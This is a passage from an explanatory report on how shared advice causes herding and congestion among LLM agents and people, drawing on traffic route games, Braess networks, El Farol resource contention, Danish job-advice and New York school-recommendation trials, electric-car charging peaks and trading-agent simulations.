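| Model | Minutes with tip | Minutes with warning | Took recommended road, tip | Took recommended road, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% |
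| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92 | 89 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% |

The warning made agents avoid the recommended road more in every setup except GPT-6 Luna at its default setting, where nearly all of them already avoided it. The size of the harm varied much more. Of these setups, only GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and GPT-6 Luna at its default setting consistently "froze", meaning that most agents stayed on one road and few switched.

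The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini, partly because both already avoided the recommended road when given the tip alone. The stronger lean added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their choices also varied less from day to day, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes respectively.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. It reduced the harm from the warning for GPT-5.4 mini, but it raised GPT-6 Luna's average with the bare tip from 68 minutes to 92. Luna's reasoning probably led it to the point made in the warning, even when the warning was absent. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues checked, 88% of the reasons Luna gave under the bare tip mentioned other drivers' reactions, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning.

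No single message is best for all models. In four runs with Claude and Gemini, the agents averaged 73 minutes with no report and 83 when given travel times, but travel times helped GPT-5.4 mini. A designer would need to test a message on the model that will receive it, and test it again when the model or its reasoning setting changes.

All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage the agents to anticipate a crowd, so the effect could be weaker with an ordinary prompt.

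### Warning only some of the agents

Giving the warning to a minority worked better than giving it to everyone or to no one. In this test, some of the 50 agents received the tip and warning, and the rest received the previous day's travel times.

| Agents warned | Average minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 6 | 67 |
| 12 | 63.5 |
| 19 | 65 |
| 25 | 67 |
| 31 | 72 |
| 38 | 78 |
| 44 | 87 |
| 50 | 95 |

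The average was lowest when 12 agents, or about a quarter, received the warning. In groups of 20, the lowest average was 65 minutes, when 5 agents, also a quarter, were warned.

This is because the two messages cause opposite mistakes. Agents that see travel times choose the emptier road too often, about 69.5% of the time, while warned agents choose it only 3.8% of the time. If a share x of agents receive the warning and each group behaves as it did on its own, the share choosing the emptier road is 0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x. That share is one half when x is about 0.30.

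The calculation gets the best share roughly right but underestimates travel time. With 12 warned agents, it predicts 60.2 minutes, about 3 minutes less than the agents took, because it leaves out daily variation and any change in behaviour when the groups mix.

This is closer to a crude form of private advice than to partial adoption, since every agent still receives some traffic information. The best mixture did only about as well as giving everyone the bare tip, which averaged 64 minutes. Finding that mixture required knowing in advance how agents would react to each message.

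### People and agents on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game online for 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Players earned a bonus of up to £2 that grew as their average travel time fell. The groups that saw travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and those that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. A group of this size would average 62.0 if every player chose by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw travel times and 96 when they saw the tip and warning.

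People probably did better because they differed from one another. Some usually took the emptier road while others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the game. These opposing habits balanced out, although the experiment does not prove that this kept traffic even. With the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the recommended road in fewer than 10% of rounds, but only 11 of 120 people did. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions for people did not ask them to consider how others would react.

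In a second experiment, another 240 people played alongside GPT agents in 24 mixed groups of 20. Everyone saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents in group | People's minutes | Agents' minutes | Group average | People taking the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

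The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, 62% of the people took it in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% in the last ten rounds. They seem to have learned this from their travel times rather than from knowing the share of agents in their group. Their average estimates of that share were 63%, 67% and 69% when the true share was 25%, 50% and 75%.

These results fit the earlier arithmetic for the two-road game, in which drivers who notice a crowd can restore an even split unless more than half of all drivers follow the same advice. With 5 agents, the people balanced the roads, and neither the people nor the agents were worse off. With 10, the group average was still close to 60 minutes, but the agents took about 9 minutes longer than the people.

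With 15 agents on one road, the best five people can do is use the other. The agents' trips then last 80 minutes and the people's last 40, for an average of 70. The actual results were close to this limit.

Partial adoption therefore works well against herding when the other drivers adapt, but those who rely on the shared model bear most of the remaining loss. If users suffered their agents' delays themselves, they would have good reason to stop delegating once many others used the same model. The experiment did not test whether they would, because the delays affected only players' scores in a game.

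The comparison between group sizes also has statistical limits. Traffic was less even with 15 agents than with 5 in all eight sets of groups, which gives a p-value of 0.0039 if the sets are independent. But some sets recruited players at the same time. Treating connected sets as single units raises the p-value to 0.0625 or 0.25, depending on how strict the grouping is, and these are the lowest values possible with so few units. Groups that needed more people also filled first, and early arrivals may have differed from late ones.

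### Braess's network with 18 agents

The two-road game can reveal herding but not Braess's paradox. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested for both by having 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a small Braess network for 40 rounds. An agent on a narrow road loses 10 points for every agent on that road, including itself, and an agent on a wide road always loses 210.

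Without a bridge between the two routes, the agents should split 9 to 9 and lose 300 points each. With a bridge that takes no points to cross, an agent always loses at least 30 fewer points on the route across it than on either of the others, so everyone should take it and lose 360. The lowest possible average loss is about 297.8 points, which occurs when two, three or four agents cross the bridge.

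Goodyear and colleagues varied how the prompt presented earlier rounds. It included either a full transcript of the exchange or a short summary, and either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. It also gave either the agent's payoff or its "regret", meaning how many more points the best route would have earned.

If u and v agents use the two narrow roads and b agents use the bridge, the total cost is 10u² + 10v² + 210(18 − b). Because u and v are squared, the average cost rises when traffic on the narrow roads varies more between rounds, even if the average number of agents on each route stays the same. The table below applies this formula to the route counts that Goodyear and colleagues report, treating their measures of spread as standard deviations between rounds. Costs are rounded to the nearest 5 points.

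| History in the prompt | Agents on the bridge | Cost without bridge | Cost with bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 360 | 350 |
| Transcript, payoffs, own choices | 8.3 | 360 | 325 |
| Transcript, regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 350 | 330 |
| Transcript, regret, own choices | 17.5 | 370 | 355 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 | 315 | 320 |
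| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 15.9 | 305 | 345 |
| Summary, regret, everyone's choices | 17.4 | 310 | 355 |
| Summary, regret, own choices | 17.7 | 305 | 360 |
| Equilibrium | 18 | 300 | 360 |

Agents with summaries showed the paradox in all four versions, though only slightly when the summary gave payoffs and everyone's choices. In a 2009 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues with the same costs, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people took the bridge, so agents in most of the summary versions came closer to equilibrium than people did.

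Agents with transcripts did the opposite, and they lost fewer points with the bridge than without it. Without the bridge, they swung between the two routes, and the quieter route had only about 15% of the agents in a typical round. Each agent loses 390 points when all 18 take the same old route, but at most 360 when they all take the bridge. The bridge therefore limited the damage from herding. Researchers who measured only the points lost with the bridge could easily confuse the harm from herding with the harm from Braess's paradox.

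Regret shows an agent what it would have gained by taking the best route, which is the kind of information an accurate fastest-route recommender provides. When the summaries included everyone's choices, replacing payoffs with regret raised the average number of agents on the bridge from 10.9 to 17.4 and the cost from about 320 to 355. The better information brought the agents closer to equilibrium, which made them worse off on this network.

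Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents given transcripts often reacted only to the latest round, which would explain the swings. They based this on an informal reading of the agents' answers. They also tested only one, now old, model, and newer models may handle long transcripts better.

### Competing for limited capacity

Agents may also have to share computing power, electricity or bandwidth, and can overload the supply if too many request it at once. Mori and Johnson studied this in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), using a version of the El Farol problem. Three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. Agents that requested a unit scored +1 if total demand stayed within capacity and −1 if it did not. Agents that did not request one scored +1 if demand exceeded capacity and −1 otherwise.

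With four agents and a capacity of two, groups using large models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups using smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent instead tossed a fair coin to decide whether to make a request, three or more would do so, overloading the system, in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%.

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can produce worse collective results, but they note that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts. In groups of three large-model agents sharing one unit, the overload rate was 25% when the prompts made all three cautious and 89% when they made all three optimistic.

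Coin tossing is a demanding standard here because it does not match the agents' goal. If the other three agents toss coins, a request succeeds half the time, while holding back succeeds only when all three make requests, or one time in eight. A self-interested agent would therefore always make a request.

The two choices are equally good only when every agent requests with a probability of about 0.65, which would cause overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' result is close to this, so it does not show that they coordinated badly given their incentives, but the large models did worse.

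Mori and Johnson attribute such failures to agents reasoning alike. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Even a weak correlation therefore matters in a large group. With 50 agents, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance almost six times as large as it would be if they chose independently.

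But correlation alone cannot explain the large models' result, because the agents also asked too often. If four agents average two requests a round, at most two-thirds of rounds can have three or more requests, and here 72.5% did.

### Can language-model agents randomise?

The agents in these experiments were not told to randomise, so the evidence on whether they could is indirect. It suggests designers should not rely on a model to make independent random choices.

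The GPT agents that saw the bare tip came closest to random behaviour, choosing each road about half the time. But the variance of the daily share on each road was about five times what 50 independent coin tosses would give. By the variance formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.09 between agents, which explains most of the gap between their 64 minutes and the 60.8 minutes that coin tosses would give.

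Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, is not enough. When Ezaki and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, the agents that saw the warning still froze in every run, and the average fell by only 2.5 minutes. If a model assigns one road a very high probability, random sampling rarely picks another.

Mori and Johnson compared a temperature of 0.7 with a program that reversed the agent's final choice 15% of the time. They report that the program kept decisions more random, but they don't give each method's overload rate. They recommend that a language model set the probabilities and a random-number generator make each choice.

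In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) also cite earlier work, including two studies of rock-paper-scissors, as evidence that language-model agents struggle to reach stable play when equilibrium requires them to randomise their own choices.

Their own experiment tested a related division of labour. One DeepSeek-V3.1 agent represented all the travellers between each origin and destination, and the share of travellers on each route served as the agent's probability of choosing that route. In one version, the model set the new shares itself every day, and traffic on three test networks mostly kept swinging for all 50 simulated days.

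In the other version, the model only named the routes that travellers should use more, and a fixed rule adjusted the shares. Each adjustment on day t was proportional to 1/(t + 3), so the changes became smaller over time. Traffic came close to equilibrium in about ten days. Sun and Li explain that the model did not reduce its own adjustments over time, even though its prompt contained the history it needed to do so.

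Like the gradual switching described earlier, this fixed rule can prevent herding but not Braess's paradox.

### Would a mixture of models help?

Herding may arise because agents think alike. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that whether using several different models helps depends on how scarce the resource is. Using a mix of models increased overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and reduced them when it was above.

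The experiment used seven agents built on six small, older models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model took a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one. A separate program, which was given the capacity, converted the prediction into a probability of making a request, then used that probability to decide at random whether the agent made one. In some versions, agents also learned from their results or formed groups with similar agents.

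This does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the "identical models" in the baseline were not language models. Johnson calculated their results by assuming independent coin tosses, with the probability of a request set to capacity divided by the number of agents. The comparison is therefore between a mixture of language models and random choices already adjusted to the capacity. Johnson also calculated results for identical agents that learn from experience. These did worst of all when the resource was scarce, so diversity looks helpful compared with them.

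The two lines cross where they do because, in the version where agents formed groups, average demand stayed at around three or four requests even when capacity was higher. That is far too many for a capacity of one, and these agents overloaded the system 91.5% of the time, compared with 26% for the adjusted coins. At a capacity of six, the agents almost never caused an overload, while the coins caused one 34% of the time, but the agents left two or three units unused.

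Ezaki and colleagues did not test a mixture of models, but their results give a better idea of when one might help. A mixture helps only if its models make opposite mistakes, and models from different companies may not. With the warning, only 4% of GPT-5.4 mini agents without reasoning took the recommended road, as did 13% of Claude agents and 13% of Gemini agents. If each model behaved the same way in a mixed group, an equal mixture would put about 10% of agents on that road, and the average journey would still take at least 86 minutes.

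With the bare tip, however, GPT-6 Luna at its default setting takes the recommended road 5% of the time, while GPT-5.4 mini with low reasoning, from the same company, takes it 69% of the time. A group of 30% Luna agents and 70% mini agents would split almost evenly between the roads. Daily variation would probably keep the average a few minutes above 60, as it did when only some agents received the warning. The right proportions would also depend on the message's wording, so a mixture that works for one message could fail with the next.

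## Do the same effects appear in job search, electricity use and markets?

Shared advice can cause crowding in job search and electricity use much as it does on roads. In a Danish trial, online job advice raised working hours and earnings where fewer than half of local job seekers received it, but had no benefit where more than three-quarters did. Financial markets fit the analysis less well, because prices respond to trades and acting alike can be useful.

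The road analysis applies where capacity is limited, each extra user makes an option worse for the others, and advice reaches many people before anyone can see the load it creates. Job vacancies meet these conditions. Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023) point out in *ReCon* that a vacancy typically goes to one person, so recommending it to many job seekers frustrates most of them and may leave other vacancies unfilled.

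Uniform advice helps when people gain by making the same choice. If 100 colleagues each toss a coin to choose between two messaging apps, each shares an app with only about half of the others. If a public tip named one app, everyone would be connected by following it, and nobody would gain by ignoring it. Randomised choices and partial adoption would both do harm here by splitting the colleagues between the two apps.

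### A job-advice trial with different adoption shares

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of partial adoption. It covered 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark in March 2019, who had to log in to a public job site at least once a week. The site showed some people the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they were looking for, suggestions for other occupations, or both. The control group saw only general information about the site.

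The researchers randomly divided Denmark's 98 municipalities into three groups. In ten municipalities no job seekers received advice, in 44 about 60% did, and in the other 44 about 90% did. Because people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, the researchers included these when calculating the local share of advised job seekers, which ranged from 10% to 91%.

The table shows how many more hours advised job seekers worked over the following year than unadvised ones in regions with a similar share. The average was 779 hours.

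| Local share receiving advice | Suggested occupations | Vacancy numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 50% | +75.6 | +73.0 | +51.6 |
| 50% to 75% | +2.6 | +19.9 | +3.7 |
| above 75% | −12.7 | −5.8 | −9.8 |

In the first row, each type of advice on its own raised hours by more than 9% and earnings by about 8.5%. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the researchers' own summary for IZA World of Labor, gives a lower figure of "more than 5%" for both. In the last row, the advised group did about as well as the control group.

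Unadvised job seekers did not lose out as the share of people receiving advice rose, and may have gained slightly. The best share for job seekers as a whole therefore depends on how quickly the benefit to advised people shrinks. Altmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to hours and earnings. For either type of advice on its own, these lines imply that the average job seeker gains most when between 42% and 52% of job seekers receive it. If everyone received it, the implied effect on the average job seeker would range from a 2.3% loss of hours to a 0.7% gain in earnings. These figures are rough because regions mixed the types of advice and the estimated effect on unadvised people is imprecise.

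The pattern is closer to the example of a safe road and a risky road than to the 4,000-driver Braess network, because the advantage of having the advice disappears as more job seekers get it. Adoption might therefore stop growing if job seekers could see that the advice no longer helped.

Altmann and colleagues attribute the vanishing benefit to advised job seekers competing for the same jobs. Their application data fit this explanation but do not establish it. In the first four weeks, each ten-point rise in the share of local job seekers who were advised meant only about 2% more applications per vacancy for advised people. Unadvised people faced about 9% fewer applications per vacancy, yet their hours and earnings barely improved.

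An ordinary trial could have missed these effects. When the researchers compared advised and unadvised people without considering the share of people advised in each area, suggesting occupations had no clear effect after a year, and showing vacancy numbers raised hours worked by only 2.2%.

### Recommenders that spread job seekers out

A recommender can send people to different jobs instead of limiting how many receive advice. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, tested this in a French trial with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 employers. They set the probability of recommending each employer to each job seeker so as to maximise total expected hiring, allowing for the lower value of each extra application to the same employer. They then drew the recommendations at random using these probabilities, and about 500,000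 people received them by email.

This is randomised private advice, and people had good reason to follow it, because applications to the recommended employers were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average employer on the platform. But the emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by only 1%, partly because they increased the share of people applying to a recommended employer by just one percentage point or so.

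The trial does not show that spreading job seekers out caused the gain, because no group received recommendations that ignored crowding. Behaghel and colleagues also varied how many recommendations each employer received. Applications seemed less likely to succeed when an employer received more of them, but the estimate was imprecise. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes a recommender that does not account for crowding. It ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker, and the paper acknowledges that this may send many people to the same vacancy.

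Spreading recommendations evenly across jobs works less well when some of those jobs rarely become available. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studied Timee, a Japanese platform where workers save types of job and get a notification when an employer posts a shift. Recommending the jobs that workers were most likely to save directed attention to popular ones with few shifts, and 57.6% of active job seekers found work in simulations. Fixed limits on how often the platform recommended each job raised the figure to 64.2%, and giving more recommendations to jobs with unfilled shifts raised it to 70.0%.

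Timee then used the last of these methods in Aomori prefecture for a month in early 2026, with neighbouring Iwate as the comparison. Completed matches rose, but the share of posted shifts that workers filled did not change detectably. Because the comparison covered only two prefectures, a local event could also explain the rise.

### School recommendations in New York

Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, found the same problem in New York City's high school admissions. Students rank the programmes they want, and a central algorithm assigns each student to one of them. The city also tells students their chance of getting into each programme, labelling it "High" if it is at least 99%. But recommending a programme to everyone with a high chance can make the forecast wrong, because it attracts applicants who were not counted in the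 forecast.

Chiang and colleagues simulated what would happen if 20% of students followed their recommendations.

| Recommendation method | Students receiving recommendations | Acceptance rate at recommended programmes | Students placed in a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| every suitable programme | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| a cap for each programme | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| the same caps, shared more evenly among students | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

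A cap alone prevented most rejections but placed slightly fewer students in recommended programmes. Sharing the capped recommendations more evenly gave better results than no cap, because each student can take only one place and gains little from a long list. A public version of the advice, which gave everyone at the same middle school the same list, did much worse, and most programmes rejected more than half of their applicants.

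Crowding did the most harm to students with few alternatives. Without caps, students with one suitable programme got into it 51.6% of the time, compared with 91.3% for students who had at least five suitable programmes and applied to one of them. Capping and sharing the recommendations raised these figures to 76.2% and 95.8%.

The city tested this method in the 2025–26 admissions season. Of 444 students who received capped recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5% applied to a programme that the method would have recommended to them. The shares who got places were 5.6% and 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No student was rejected by a recommended programme, but the trial was so small that this might have been true without caps, and it had no group with uncapped recommendations for comparison.

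Caps also depend on old data. When Chiang and colleagues recalculated them using applications from the trial year, the cap fell to zero at four of the 15 programmes, mainly because more students had applied there. Caps cannot create places either, so at a full programme each student who gains a place displaces another, whereas on a road better advice can reduce the total travel time.

### Electric cars and the midnight peak

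Electric cars can overload a local grid if they all start charging when a cheap rate begins. Suppose 200 cars each charge at 7 kilowatts (kW) for three hours, and homes use another 1,000 kW in the evening and 400 kW overnight. A share α of the cars start at midnight, when electricity becomes cheap, and the rest start at 6 p.m. The total load is 2,400 − 1,400α kW in the evening and 400 + 1,400α kW after midnight.

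| Share of cars using the cheap rate (α) | Evening load (kW) | Load after midnight (kW) | Peak (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 1/2 | 1,700 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| 5/7 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Adoption works best here at about 71%. Above that, the cheap rate creates a new peak at midnight, which grows as adoption rises but stays below the original evening peak even at full adoption.

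Staggered starts work better only if they are far enough apart. Suppose all 200 cars use the cheap rate, which lasts until 6 a.m.

| When each car starts | Peak (kW) |
|---|---|
| midnight | 1,800 |
| a random moment in the first ten minutes | 1,800 |
| a random moment between midnight and 3 a.m. | 1,800 |
| midnight or 3 a.m., by coin toss | about 1,140 |
| half at midnight, half at 3 a.m. | 1,100 |

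Random delays lower the peak only if some cars finish charging before others begin. With delays of up to three hours, the first car is still charging when the last one starts, so the load rises more gradually but reaches the same peak. The gradual rise still helps, because a sudden jump in demand can disturb the grid. Regulations adopted in Great Britain in 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default.

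If the cheap rate is the same all night, the midnight peak is not herding under the deviation test, because an owner who waited until 3 a.m. to charge would save nothing. The peak burdens the grid, much as detours burdened residents of Leonia. The owner would also lose nothing by waiting, provided the car was ready by morning, so randomised advice is much easier to follow here than on the Braess network.

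### Trading agents that read the same information

Trading agents also act more alike when they read the same documents. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested language-model agents that looked up documents before trading cryptocurrencies. The agents saw the same market data and could not communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from 0% to 100%, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41.

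This would make the combined position of 50 agents about seven times as variable, according to the variance formula that Mori and Johnson used for shared resources, if each agent's behaviour varied as much as before. Song does report larger swings in the agents' combined positions, but no systematic improvement in their average profits. These were backtests, which replay past prices, so the agents' trades could not affect prices. The backtests therefore show that shared information makes agents act alike, but not how much profit they would lose as a result.

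In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which trades did move the price. They first gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. After they removed each model's response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the remaining behaviour was more similar between more capable models. Having the same developer made no clear difference, so mixing models from different companies may not make trading more varied. But the 21 pairs they compared were not independent, because they all came from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

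In the market simulation, agents based on the same model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. Acting alike helped here because buying an underpriced asset pushes its price towards its value.

The result reversed when every agent also read commentary that falsely said the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors then grew with the share of agents and reached five to seven times the level in a market with only noise traders.

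Ross and colleagues conclude that more capable models can create greater risk for the whole market, but their experiments support this only indirectly. They measured how similar different models were in one test, but each simulated market contained copies of a single model, and they tried only three models in these markets. When information was accurate, the size of the agents' orders explained the differences between the three models.

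Evidence from other simulated markets is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites one study in which similar prompts led to correlated trading. It also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Nobody has tested which pattern is more common in live markets.

### How prices change the comparison

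The price in Ross and colleagues' model can overshoot as traffic does in the two-road game. Each round, the price changes by δ times the average net order per trader, where δ is larger in a market with little trading. If every trader orders λ units for each dollar of mispricing, the gap between price and value is multiplied by 1 − δλ each round. With λ at 1.5, close to the highest that Ross and colleagues measured, the gap shrinks steadily if δ is 0.4. If δ is 1, the price alternates between above and below value, but the gap still shrinks. If δ is 1.5, the price also alternates, and the gap grows.

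Herding in a market resembles congestion, but early buyers can profit while later ones lose. Suppose a share worth $105 is trading at $100, and ten followers of one recommender buy in turn, each raising the price by $1. The first pays $100, the last pays $109, and the price ends at $110. If it later falls to $105, the first five buyers have made money and the last four have lost it.

Followers who buy early therefore benefit from the crowd behind them, whereas drivers on a crowded road all slow one another down. Whether a follower would gain by leaving depends on their place in the queue. The sellers' gains and losses also offset the buyers', so the harm to society comes mainly from misleading prices rather than from the buyers' losses.

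A rising price can also discourage further buyers, much as a toll that rises with traffic would deter drivers. Freight markets combine this effect with limited capacity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language-model agents make choices for companies that ship goods, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to those choices. The choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's rules rather than on which models took part.

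Rewards alone may not be enough to make choices more varied. The same paper cites 2026 experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer, in which people made more varied choices when the payoffs rewarded variety, but language models continued to choose alike.
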